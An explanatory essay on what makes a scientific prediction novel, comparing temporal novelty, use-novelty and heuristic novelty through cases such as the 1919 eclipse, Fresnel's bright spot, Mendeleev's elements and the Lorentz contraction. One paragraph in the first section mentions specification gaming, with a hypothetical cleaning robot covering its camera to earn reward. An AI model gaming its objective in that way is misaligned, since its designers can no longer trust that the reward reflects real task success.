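# Temporal novelty, use-novelty and heuristic novelty: what makes a prediction novel

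## What is a novel prediction, and why is its definition disputed?

In the philosophy of science, a theory's novel predictions are its empirical consequences that are new in some sense. If they turn out to be true, they are supposed to support the theory more than agreement with familiar facts would. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether novelty adds this support. Since the 1970s they have also argued over what "novel" means, because the simplest definition, that nobody yet knew the predicted fact, has consequences that many of them cannot accept.

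Einstein fitted his general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, to some facts and used it to predict others. Its equations contain a constant whose value they leave open. Einstein set that constant so that, where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, the equations give the strength of gravity that physicists had already measured. If they had measured a stronger or weaker pull, he would have set the constant differently and the theory would have agreed just as well. Once the constant is set, the theory also implies a definite deflection for starlight that passes near the sun. Einstein published this figure before Arthur Eddington's eclipse results confirmed it in November 1919. According to Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, Joseph Thomson, the President of the Royal Society, told the *New York Times* that he could not put the theory into words for the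 common person, but that anyone could understand that Einstein had predicted the deflection and that the eclipse had proved him right.

The finished theory entails both facts, and both are true, so why should the starlight count for more? One natural answer is that Einstein brought about the first agreement but not the second. Adjusting a theory to fit a result shows the theorist's ingenuity. If the theory also agrees with a result that nobody built in, that agreement seems to need some other explanation, and the obvious one is that the theory is at least partly right.

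Philosophers use the term *accommodation* for fitting a theory to a fact that is already known. They contrast it with *prediction*, which in the early literature meant deriving a consequence that nobody had yet verified. *Predictivism* is the view that a fact supports a theory more when the theorist predicted it than when the theorist accommodated it.

### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The dispute began over hypotheses about unobservable things, such as the ether whose waves were supposed to make up light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), critics complained that anyone can adjust such a hypothesis to fit any data. John Herschel and William Whewell replied that a few of these hypotheses also predict phenomena that nobody had observed. In his *Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840), Whewell argued that agreement between untried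 facts and a speculative hypothesis "cannot be the work of chance". In *Hypothesis and Consilience*, Coko finds the same no-coincidence argument in many writers of the period.

Whewell thought it a good sign when a hypothesis predicts more facts of the kind that suggested it, but he knew that false theories can do this too. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses correctly using a theory in which the planets moved on circles upon circles. Whewell gave his highest praise to a hypothesis that explains facts of a different kind from those its author had in mind, and he called this kind of success the *consilience of inductions*. One of his favourite examples was Newton's theory of gravitation. Astronomers had inferred universal gravitation from the way the sun, moon and planets disturb one another's motions, and it then turned out to explain the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the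 direction of the earth's axis.

Astronomers, however, had known of precession since antiquity, and only its connection with gravity was new. When Whewell wrote of facts "not contemplated in its construction", he meant facts the theorist did not have in mind, regardless of when they were first observed. Two ideas of novelty were therefore already mixed together in 1840, and much of the later argument about the definition is an effort to separate them.

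In his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill wrote that fulfilled predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should lay any stress on them. His example was the wave theory of light, which had led to the prediction, confirmed by experiment, that two rays can meet and produce darkness. Mill answered that if light already obeys the laws of a vibrating fluid in all the respects known so far, nobody should be amazed when it obeys them in one more. Whewell had compared the theorist to someone who copies a long inscription and correctly guesses the last few letters while they are still covered. Mill replied that a reading that made sense of the visible letters would probably fit the rest, even if the reading was wrong.

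Mill thought that rival hypotheses could fit the same data, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so he refused to treat success with the data as independent evidence of truth. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept much of the mathematics of waves, which is roughly what Mill's position would lead one to expect. Whewell's claim that no hypothesis supported by consilience had ever proved false is harder to defend now that Einstein's theory has replaced Newton's. Mill did agree that the fit between light and waves was no accident and that the two must share some laws. But he denied that one further success does much to establish the hidden cause merely because it came later.

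In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes made a more exact case that predicting data does not in itself make a hypothesis more probable. He argued that its probability depends on how many instances there are, how they resemble one another, and what grounds the hypothesis had to begin with. His example was Bode's law, a numerical rule for the spacing of the planets. If the rule holds for seven planets, many people feel that it is more probable if an astronomer proposed it after six and then found the seventh than if he waited for all seven. Keynes thought they were mistakenly crediting the prediction with support that comes from the hypothesis's prior grounds. A hypothesis proposed before looking at the data usually has such grounds, since people seldom propose things for no reason.

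In the notation of probability the point takes one line. If two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ both entail the evidence E, then

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂).

The evidence doesn't change the ratio between them, and no term depends on which hypothesis came before the observation. Keynes applied the same reasoning to an example from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who had taken the first five poets in a biographical dictionary and found arithmetical features common to their ages at death, such as that the difference between the two digits of each age leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Peirce concluded that nobody may use cases to prove a generalisation that those same cases suggested. Keynes thought the rule about poets was bad because it rests on five instances and connects with nothing else we know, and that it would have been just as bad if Peirce had thought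 of it before looking at the ages.

### Strong and weak predictivism

Keynes argues against the claim that prediction is better in itself, which philosophers now call *strong predictivism*. His argument is compatible with *weak predictivism*, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in the theory. He names good prior grounds as one such merit.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, brings out how much such a sign can be worth. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person announces all 100 results before the first toss, and the next 99 tosses come out exactly as announced. Both people now hold the same theory T about the sequence, and the same evidence E bears on it. Yet almost everyone would bet on the second person's hundredth toss.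 If O stands for the claim that E went into the making of T, the intuition is that

P(T | E & not-O) > P(T | E & O).

Maher takes the second person's success as persuasive evidence of a reliable method for predicting the tosses. This also answers Keynes's remark that a lucky guess gains nothing from being made before the result was known. A guesser would get 99 fair tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the run of successes is a reason to think that the person wasn't guessing. But the example is persuasive because nobody can see how the second person makes the predictions. When a theory and its grounds can be inspected, as they can in physics, the track record adds less.

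Weak predictivists also take successful prediction as a sign of other merits, such as not overfitting the data. Overfitting can happen when a theory has too many *free parameters*, quantities that it leaves open and that scientists must set from data, like the constant in Einstein's equations. A curve with enough free parameters can pass through almost any set of points, but it then fits the measurement errors too and predicts new points badly. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober therefore treat predictive success as evidence that a theorist has not overfitted. They add that prediction carries no further weight once a statistical test has shown directly that the number of parameters is reasonable. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, accept this reasoning but doubt that it makes prediction unnecessary in practice, because scientists never have such a complete view of their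 theories and evidence. They think prediction is a proxy for several different merits, depending on what the scientist is inferring and from what.

Strong predictivism makes the further claim that prediction would still count extra after we had learned everything about the theorist's method, the free parameters and the prior grounds. Syrjänen describes two principles that conflict with this claim. The first, which many philosophers accept, is that support should depend only on the theory, the evidence and background knowledge, and whether a theorist used a fact is an accident of biography. The second is that good reasoners use all the evidence they have, whereas under predictivism a theorist appears to gain from not knowing something or leaving it aside. Syrjänen concludes by rejecting novelty as the mark of a good prediction.

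### What hangs on the definition

For Karl Popper, the question was whether a theory is scientific at all. He had become convinced that Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could explain any event, because their adherents could always adjust the explanation afterwards. Relativity impressed him because it made a definite prediction about starlight that the eclipse could have refuted. He held that no evidence, including the success of this prediction, can make a theory probable, so he was a predictivist only in the broad sense that he ranked prediction above accommodation.

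Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, shifted the question from single theories to series of them. He started from the observation that scientists rarely give up a central idea at the first failure. Whewell had already described an example from the chemistry of phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from things as they burn. When chemists began to weigh the products of burning, the results went against the theory, and some of them rescued it by supposing that phlogiston makes whatever contains it lighter. The *core claim* here is that burning releases phlogiston. The supposition about its weight is an *auxiliary claim*, one of the more specific assumptions that scientists add to a core to get testable results and can change without changing the core. Lakatos called the core claims the hard core and the auxiliary claims the protective belt. A *research programme* is a series of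 theories T₁, T₂, … Tₙ with a shared core and shared guidance for developing them.

Scientists may revise auxiliary claims as often as they like, so Lakatos used novel facts to distinguish growth from mere repair. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new theory in the series predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if such predictions also come true. A programme that is not even theoretically progressive is to that extent pseudoscientific. These judgements depend on how "novel" is defined. A respectable programme may fail under a strict definition, while programmes that only patch their theories will pass under a lax one. Douglas and Magnus report that philosophers in the 1970s spent much of their effort on what the word should mean.

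From the 1980s the question became one of degree. Most predictivists now grant that accommodated facts give a theory some support, and they ask how much more a predicted fact gives. A mistake about whether a fact is novel therefore matters less on this view. But the distinction still matters for judging how well a particular fact supports a particular theory, and in the dispute over scientific realism, where many realists appeal to novel successes in particular as their reason for believing that a theory is true.

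### Three criteria and a hard case

Three definitions have dominated the discussion. Popper's criterion, *temporal novelty*, requires that nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory. Elie Zahar's criterion, *heuristic novelty*, requires that the fact was not part of the problem-situation that governed the theory's construction. John Worrall's criterion, *use-novelty*, requires that the theorist did not use the fact in building the theory, whether or not anyone knew it. Many authors also call Worrall's criterion "heuristic novelty", but the two criteria differ, since a theorist can set out to explain a fact and still build the theory without using it.

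The bending of starlight satisfies all three criteria and the measured strength of gravity satisfies none, but the orbit of Mercury may satisfy only some of them. Its point of closest approach to the sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed that general relativity gives the correct rate. The success was therefore not novel by Popper's criterion. It may have been novel by the other two, depending on which problems Einstein was trying to solve and which facts he used, and historians disagree about that.

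Warnings about artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty, but the cases are less clear-cut. *Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies a system's stated objective in a way its designers did not intend; when the objective is a reward signal, researchers also call it reward hacking. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt might cover the camera. Writers who warned that more capable machines would game their specifications already knew of simpler machines that had done so. Later instances are therefore not novel merely because they came after the warnings. Whether they are novel depends on what the writers knew, what they were trying to explain, and whether their argument needed the examples they had.

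## Must the fact have been unknown when the prediction was made?

Philosophers usually credit Popper with the criterion of temporal novelty, but he stated a slightly different one. In the lecture *Science*, which he reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper (1957) held that a confirmation should count only if it results from a risky prediction. He called a prediction risky if people who did not have the theory would have expected an outcome incompatible with it. This criterion concerns expectations, and he did not specify when the fact had to become known. But people do not expect the opposite of what they have already seen, so later philosophers read the passage as also requiring that the fact be unknown.

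Lakatos took over both ideas. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) described novel facts as facts that the older theory makes improbable or even forbids. He also required a progressive programme to discover new facts, though he explained in a note that "prediction" included "postdiction", the derivation of facts already known. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts*, takes Lakatos's phrase "hitherto unexpected" to require that the fact was previously unknown and that accepted knowledge made it improbable. He thinks Lakatos then weakened this standard by also counting new explanations of old facts.

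A fact can be unknown and still be what everyone expects. Suppose someone has seen a white swan, concludes that all swans are white, and predicts the colour of the next one. Nobody has seen that swan, so the prediction is temporally novel. Lakatos used the example to show that such a generalisation is no progress, since it can lead only to more facts of the same kind. Popper had a similar complaint about the psychologist Alfred Adler. When Popper described a child's case to him, Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". The child's behaviour was unknown when Adler devised the theory, but in Popper's view it gave the theory no support, because Adler could have explained any other behaviour equally well.

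A known fact can be very improbable given everything else people believe. Scientists had watched tiny particles jitter in water for decades before Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski explained that molecules were hitting them. Thermodynamics, as most physicists then understood it, gave no reason to expect a motion that never runs down. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) points out in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* that scientists took this old observation as significant evidence for the new theory.

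Probability theory shows why improbability should matter. If a theory T entails the evidence E, then

P(T | E) / P(T) = 1 / P(E),

where P(E) is how probable E was before it came in. Someone who was 95 per cent sure that the next swan would be white should become only about 5 per cent more confident in a theory that entails it. Evidence with a prior probability of 5 per cent multiplies the probability of the theory by twenty. Like Keynes's comparison of two hypotheses, the formula has no term for the date. Read literally, it does imply that a fact gives no support once everyone knows it, since P(E) is then 1. Colin Howson's remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is to use the probability that E would have for someone who did not know it. With that repair an old fact can support a theory strongly, provided that the rest of our beliefs would have led us to expect something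 else.

### Support that depends on the calendar

If a fact had to be unknown as well as improbable to support a theory, support would depend on when people happened to make their observations. Worrall asked why that should matter, and said that if scientists do care about the order of theory and evidence, philosophers could only record this as a brute fact. Richard Swinburne also holds that the order is normally irrelevant, but he allows that the date of the hypothesis matters in abnormal cases, where the background evidence has a special character.

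The outbreak of war in 1914 may have determined whether general relativity predicted the bending of light before astronomers measured it. Einstein's first figure for the deflection at the edge of the sun was 0.87 seconds of arc. Newtonian physics gives the same figure if light consists of particles that gravity attracts, and Popper conceded in a footnote that classical theory could yield about half of the final effect. A German expedition led by Erwin Freundlich went to the Crimea to test the figure during the eclipse of 21 August 1914, but Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and the Russians arrested the astronomers. The historian Stephen Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, observes that accurate measurements would have shown a deflection twice as large as Einstein had predicted. Einstein announced the corrected figure of 1.74 seconds only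 on 18 November 1915. Had the war begun a month later, astronomers might already have known the deflection when general relativity reached its final form. The theory would then have lost its most famous novel prediction, even though its equations and the deflection itself would have been the same.

A defender of Popper's criterion can reply that this is the right verdict, because Einstein would have heard of a measurement that contradicted him and might have revised the theory to match it. But the criterion gives the same verdict even if he had not heard of the measurement. Suppose that there had been an eclipse on 17 November 1915, the day before Einstein's announcement, and that an observer had recorded the deflection but no word of it had reached Berlin. The measurement would not have influenced Einstein, who would have done exactly what he did in fact. Yet if the fact must be unknown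 to everybody, his prediction would not have been novel. It would have been novel if clouds had delayed the observer by two days, and it is hard to believe that the weather could make this difference to how well the evidence supports a theory.

Perhaps, then, the fact need only be unknown to certain people. Mayo reports that some philosophers count a fact as known only when the scientific community in general knows it. On this definition, the prediction is still novel if the observer keeps the notebook private. But if the observer had published at once in a journal that Einstein hadn't seen, the prediction would not be novel, even though the article would have affected his reasoning no more than the notebook did. The definition also wrongly counts some accommodated facts as novel predictions. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, and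 then publicly pretends to predict it. Her prediction would count as novel because nobody else knows the evidence.

Other philosophers, including Michael Gardner, ask only what the theorist knew. By this test, Einstein's prediction is novel and the dishonest scientist's is not, as expected. But the dates in the public record no longer settle whether a prediction is novel, so a historian must find out what the theorist had read or heard by a particular day. If two people propose the same theory on the same day, the same fact may support it to a different degree for each of them.

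### The white spot

These questions also arise for the case that philosophers cite most often after the eclipse. The French Academy of Sciences held a prize competition on diffraction, the spreading of light at the edges of objects. Most of its members believed, as Newton had, that light consists of particles. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel, a young engineer, submitted an essay that treated light as a wave. He regarded every part of an advancing wave as the source of further small waves, and he gave an integral that adds up their contributions. He claimed that one could use this integral to calculate the brightness at any point behind an obstacle.

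The mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, who supported the rival particle theory, sat on the committee that judged the essays. Fresnel's integral is very hard to solve for most obstacles, but Poisson noticed that it becomes easy at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc. All points on the rim are equally far from that centre, so the waves from the rim arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Fresnel's theory therefore implies a bright spot in the middle of the shadow. According to *The spot in the shadow* (Crease, 2014), the spot had to be as bright as if the disc were not there, and Poisson thought this so obviously absurd that it would refute the theory. The prediction was therefore very risky in Popper's sense.

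No record of Poisson's calculation survives. Fresnel later published a simpler one of his own, without the integral, and Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and Duhemian realism*, goes through it step by step. Fresnel divided the wave around the disc into rings of equal area, so chosen that light from each ring travels half a wavelength further than light from the ring inside it. Light from neighbouring rings then arrives with crests meeting troughs. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the contributions of successive rings, starting at the rim of the disc, the total is

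a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + … = a₁/2 + (a₁/2 − a₂ + a₃/2) + (a₃/2 − a₄ + a₅/2) + …

Neighbouring rings contribute almost equally, so each bracket is about zero. Half of each ring's light cancels against the ring inside it and half against the ring outside. The innermost ring has no inner neighbour, so half of its contribution, a₁/2, is left over. Fresnel assumed that very distant rings add nothing. Without the disc, the same sum would start from a small ring at the centre, and because the rings have the same area, the result would be the same.

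François Arago, who headed the committee and knew Thomas Young's earlier work on waves, did the experiment. He stuck a metal disc, two millimetres across, to a glass plate with wax, lit it with a flame through filters, and saw the spot. Fresnel won the prize.

People rarely see the spot by accident, because the disc has to be very nearly circular. Leconte cites computer simulations in which ripples of a tenth of a millimetre along the rim almost eliminate it. But Crease reports that two scientists had noticed the spot about a century earlier and had not known what to make of it. Accounts usually identify them as the astronomers Joseph-Nicolas Delisle and Giacomo Filippo Maraldi, who described experiments on shadows in 1715 and 1723. If a novel fact must be one that nobody has ever observed, this textbook example of a novel prediction was not novel. Poisson can hardly have known of the sightings,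 since he thought the spot impossible. It is unclear whether the scientific community knew of the spot when the sightings were in print but its members had forgotten them.

Poisson calculated that the spot would appear before Arago tested for it, and Fresnel published his own calculation after the test. If novelty depended on the date of the derivation, Poisson's would support the wave theory better than Fresnel's, although both derive the same fact from the same theory. Leconte finds it hard to see why the timing should bear on whether the theory is true. Using the date of the theory instead avoids the problem, because Fresnel had proposed it before Arago looked for the spot.

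Philosophers also disagree about how much the spot helped the theory at the time. In 1983, Ronald Giere used it to show how persuasive a successful novel prediction can be, since a committee full of believers in particles gave its prize to a wave theorist. Worrall went back to the committee's report in 1989 and noted that Arago, who wrote it, dealt with the spot briefly. Worrall argued that the committee was more impressed by how closely Fresnel's formula fitted the measured positions of the fringes at the edges of shadows. Physicists had long known about such fringes.

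The judges' later conduct supports Worrall. Poisson and his fellow committee members Pierre-Simon Laplace and Jean-Baptiste Biot did not become wave theorists, and Leconte notes that supporters of the particle theory reworked it to account for diffraction. The judges could reward the best mathematical treatment of the subject without accepting Fresnel's view of what light was. If Arago had seen no spot, that would presumably have counted against the essay. Both sides can grant this, but it does not show that the success counted for more because the result was new.

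### How physicists weighed the eclipse

The reception of general relativity makes a better test, because physicists had an old fact and a new one to compare. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, looked at what they wrote about light bending and about Mercury's orbit. If scientists give extra credit for temporal novelty, they should have ranked light bending higher and given its novelty as the reason. The wording of the literature makes this easy to misjudge. Physicists say that a theory "predicts" whatever they can deduce from it, and they wrote freely of the "three predictions" of general relativity when one of the three was Mercury's orbit. (The remaining one was the gravitational redshift, a lengthening of the waves of light that leaves a massive body.)

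In the first two or three years after the eclipse announcement, most of the physicists who commented in print gave light bending and Mercury's orbit equal weight. Those who put light bending first did so because they thought the data more definitive. Over the following two decades, experts came to see Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation drew on a deeper part of the theory. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly said that the results meant more because two of the three effects had been unknown when Einstein developed the theory. The astronomer Donald Menzel wrote something similar in 1929.

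Arthur Compton, another exception, thought his own prediction of how X-rays would rebound from electrons was better evidence for the quantum theory of light than Einstein's account of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He said the theory had not been "especially designed" for his effect. Brush remarks that neither physicists nor historians have endorsed the claim. Compton's reason concerns what the theory was designed to explain, and doesn't directly depend on when the effect became known.

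Brush also argues that light bending was the less secure of the two tests because it was new. Astronomers had tried for decades to explain Mercury's motion within Newton's physics. They could do it by changing the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to something like 2.01, but this spoiled the excellent agreement for the other planets. After so many failures, it seemed unlikely that anybody would find a good alternative to Einstein's explanation. Nobody had made a comparable effort with light bending. Soon after the eclipse, critics suggested that an extended atmosphere around the sun was refracting the starlight. Einstein's supporters replied that an atmosphere dense enough to do this would slow passing comets, which does not happen. It took them until about 1930 to dispose of all such proposals.

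A case from atomic physics shows that this danger was real. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld combined relativity with Niels Bohr's model of the atom and predicted a small change in the spectrum, which Friedrich Paschen confirmed the same year. Physicists counted this as important evidence for the model until they replaced it with quantum mechanics in 1925. Sommerfeld's formula then turned out to follow from the new theory as well.

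Brush concludes, in line with Mill, that the chief advantage of a successful novel prediction over an equally successful explanation is publicity. The publicity mattered to science because it forced physicists to examine a theory that many would otherwise have ignored, but it is not a reason to believe the theory. Brush's evidence has limits, some of which he concedes. Light bending and Mercury's orbit differed in the quality of the data and in their theoretical importance, and these differences could mask a small bonus for novelty. Physicists may also be influenced by considerations they don't mention in print. Still, if novelty had added much weight, it would be odd for so few people to have mentioned it.

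The eclipse also raised a worry about biased observers. Eddington was convinced of Einstein's theory before he took his photographs, and some astronomers suspected that he had selected the data that agreed with it. Many of them were satisfied only after Robert Trumpler and W. W. Campbell repeated the test at the Australian eclipse of 1922. Bias could also work against the theory. Heber Curtis, who disliked relativity, had a photographic plate from the 1918 eclipse that agreed very well with Einstein's figure, but he averaged it with another plate that showed no effect and announced that Einstein was wrong. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Mayo quotes, points out that when a prediction comes first, the theorist cannot know the result but the experimenter knows the prediction. Brush accuses predictivists of a double standard because they distrust theorists who know the facts but trust observers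 who know the theory. He suggests that it might be just as reasonable to give more weight to observations made before the prediction.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

Brush came to a different result about the periodic table. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the sixty-three known elements by atomic weight, so that elements with similar properties recurred at intervals. He left gaps where the pattern required an undiscovered element, and he could predict that element's properties by interpolating between its neighbours. In 1871 he predicted that the element below aluminium would have an atomic weight of about 68, a density 5.9 times that of water and a low melting point. In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who did not know of the prediction, discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of just under 70 and melts at 30 °C. Lecoq first measured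 its density as 4.7. Mendeleev wrote that the sample must be impure, and when Lecoq purified the metal and measured again, he obtained 5.9. The most striking agreement therefore came from a measurement that Lecoq repeated because Mendeleev had told him what to expect.

Chemists found two more of the missing elements, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. Mendeleev also predicted elements that do not exist, including two lighter than hydrogen. In a 1996 study, Brush searched British and American textbooks and journals of the period for chemists' reasons for accepting the periodic law. Chemists paid the law little attention before the discovery of gallium and a great deal afterwards, and many writers mentioned the new elements. Brush concluded that in this case chemists gave extra credit to the prediction of unknown facts, although they also valued the orderly arrangement of the known elements.

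Predictivists had already used the episode to support their view. Maher pointed out that the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, after two of his predictions had come true, whereas accommodating some sixty known elements had not earned him that honour. Eric Scerri and Worrall replied in 2001 that the Society gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had drawn up a similar table without making comparable predictions. The citation was for the discovery of the periodic relations and did not mention new elements. Scerri and Worrall also thought that the textbooks Brush relied on proved less than he supposed, because an author can list gallium among the successes of the periodic law without saying that it counts for more than the elements Mendeleev already knew.

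Samuel Schindler thinks that the case supports a weak form of temporal predictivism, in which predicting something unknown carries extra weight only insofar as it reveals that the order a theory finds among the facts is real. This would help to explain why chemists in the 1870s cared more about novelty than physicists did in the 1920s. Mendeleev could not say why properties should recur with increasing atomic weight, and a pattern without an explanation may be a product of the arranger's ingenuity. When John Newlands presented an earlier periodic arrangement to the Chemical Society in London in 1866, a member of the audience asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. The discovery of gallium was good evidence that Mendeleev's arrangement was not arbitrary in that way. Physicists had less need of such evidence because they could see from Einstein's equations how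 little room there was for adjustment.

If Schindler is right, an unknown fact mattered here as a sign of something else, as it did with Maher's coin tosses. But Douglas and Magnus think it is still unclear how much chemists were persuaded by new elements and revised atomic weights, and how much by the orderly treatment of what they already knew. Mendeleev offered both together, so the historical record can't easily separate their effects.

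### What ignorance rules out

According to the best argument for Popper's criterion, ignorance matters only because a theorist cannot adjust a theory to fit a result that nobody has. When Einstein published his figure for the deflection of starlight, nobody had measured it, so we don't need to search his notebooks to rule out that he fitted his figure to a measurement.

Mayo begins with the bombing of the World Trade Center in New York in February 1993. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, but they had all telephoned after the first news reports, which greatly weakened their credibility. A call an hour before the explosion would have been more credible, because the caller could not have learned of the bomb from the news. Similarly, if a theory predicts a fact before anyone knows it, the theory cannot have been designed to fit that fact. Douglas and Magnus point out that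 the order of events is also comparatively easy to check, since publications usually carry dates and deceptions like that of their imaginary scientist are rare.

Even this argument has an exception, which Carrier takes from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Thomas Vinci. One theory predicts an effect that nobody has yet detected, and a supporter of a rival theory modifies the rival to yield the same effect. For example, a Newtonian who read Einstein's paper in 1917 could have assumed that the sun has an atmosphere of exactly the density needed to bend starlight by 1.74 seconds of arc. The eclipse results of 1919 would then have been temporally novel for his theory too, even though he had chosen the density to match Einstein's prediction. Such cases are uncommon, and one can usually spot them because the original prediction is in print.

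A more serious limitation is that the argument works in only one direction. If nobody knew a fact, then almost always nobody fitted the theory to it, but a theorist may know a fact and not use it. Einstein knew in 1905 that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. The historian Gerald Holton showed that this failure played only a small and indirect part in Einstein's work on special relativity, although most people had believed for many years that he devised the theory to explain it. Popper's criterion still excludes the experiment because it took place in 1887.

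## Must the fact lie outside the problem the theory was built to solve?

Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed a criterion in 1973 that allows a known fact to count as novel. He wanted to make room for successes that Popper's criterion leaves out. Carrier lists three of them: Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, Bohr's derivation of the Balmer series and Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit. The Balmer series is a set of colours in the light of glowing hydrogen. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for their wavelengths λ, which in modern notation is

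1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5, …

Balmer had to take the constant in his formula from measurements. In 1913 Bohr derived the formula from his model of the atom and calculated its constant, R, from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant. Physicists had known the formula for almost thirty years by then, but the derivation still clearly supported Bohr's model.

Lakatos had tried to accommodate such cases by also counting old facts as novel when a theory explained them in a new way. Zahar thought this too generous. A new theory usually changes the meaning of the terms used to describe the facts, so it explains almost everything it covers in a new way. Einstein's concept of mass differs from Newton's, for example, so under Lakatos's relaxed rule every falling apple would be a novel fact for Einstein's theory. Old facts could also count as novel for a theory that had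 merely been patched to fit the data.

Zahar's solution was to look at what the theorist was trying to do. He called a fact novel for a hypothesis when it "did not belong to the problem-situation" that guided the theorist in constructing that hypothesis. The term *problem-situation* comes from Popper and covers the difficulties a theorist is trying to overcome, together with the theories and methods available at the time. Zahar also relied on Lakatos's notion of a *heuristic*, the guidance that members of a research programme share about how to develop it. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, describes a heuristic as machinery for solving problems. For instance, when a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonian astronomers knew to check their assumptions about atmospheric refraction. If that did not help, they could look for an unknown planet whose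 pull would explain the deviation.

Bohr's success seems to meet Zahar's criterion. His original problem was to explain why atoms are stable, given that the physics of the time implied that an electron circling a nucleus should radiate its energy away and fall in. Lakatos concludes that the Balmer formula gave Bohr's theory dramatic support, because Bohr had not set out to explain it. Kepler's laws are harder to reconcile with the criterion. Newton claimed to have deduced his law of gravitation from them. Lakatos calls this boast nonsense, since Newton's planets pull on one another and so do not move in Kepler's exact ellipses. But a fact can belong to a theorist's problem even if he reasons badly from it, and Kepler's laws were close to the centre of Newton's problem.

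### Einstein against Lorentz

Zahar introduced the criterion in a paper that asks why Einstein's research programme superseded that of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz. Both men had to reckon with the Michelson–Morley experiment. Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles and brought them together again. If light travels at speed c through a stationary ether, and the earth moves through the ether at speed v, the round trip along an arm of length L should take

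(2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) in the direction of motion, and

(2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it.

The trip in the direction of motion should therefore take slightly longer, but Michelson and Morley found no sign of the difference. In 1892 Lorentz suggested that bodies shrink in the direction in which they move through the ether, by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which makes the two times equal. George FitzGerald had proposed the same thing three years earlier. At the earth's orbital speed, the earth's diameter would shrink by only about six centimetres.

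Textbooks often cite this contraction hypothesis as the standard example of an ad hoc hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper considered a hypothesis ad hoc if it is introduced to explain a particular difficulty and cannot be tested independently. Zahar distinguished three faults that "ad hoc" can refer to, and Lorentz's hypothesis does not have all of them.

A hypothesis is ad hoc₁ in Zahar's terms if it has no novel consequences compared with the theory it replaces. Lorentz's contraction hypothesis has a novel consequence that can be tested. If the two arms differ in length, the contraction does not completely cancel the effect of the earth's motion, so the interference pattern should change over the year as the earth's speed through the ether changes.

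A hypothesis is ad hoc₂ if none of its novel predictions has come true, either because nobody has tested them or because they have failed. The contraction hypothesis was ad hoc₂ in 1892. It was still ad hoc₂ in 1932, when Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike refuted it by trying the experiment with unequal arms and finding no change. Lorentz's later theory escapes that refutation only because it also implies that moving clocks run slow.

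Finally, a hypothesis is ad hoc₃ if someone obtains it by changing the auxiliary claims in a way that "does not accord with the spirit of the heuristic of the programme". Lorentz had a defence against this charge because his argument was in the spirit of his programme, which was to explain the behaviour of matter in terms of charged particles and the ether. He argued that if the ether transmits the forces between molecules as it transmits electric forces, motion will alter those forces and a solid body will shrink by the required factor. However, he had no independent evidence about how molecular forces behave.

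Einstein also called the hypothesis ad hoc, but his objection was more fundamental. Lorentz had proved that the laws of electric and magnetic fields keep their form under a certain mathematical transformation. According to *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, he then had to assume, in effect, that the laws governing matter do so too, since otherwise experiments should have revealed the earth's motion. One can see this assumption as a generalised contraction hypothesis. Einstein instead required every law of physics to take the same form for all observers in uniform motion, and the contraction follows without any assumption about molecules. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin reads the charge of ad hocness as doubt about the theory that a hypothesis is meant to rescue. On this reading, Einstein thought that Lorentz's hypothesis hid a problem that called for a different theory.

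Einstein held his own theories to a similar standard. Hentschel (1992), in *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*, finds that between 1907 and 1927 Einstein was prepared to give up relativity if the evidence against it proved irrefutable, but not to adjust it. Hentschel suggests that Einstein thought the theory's assumptions were too interdependent to change one at a time.

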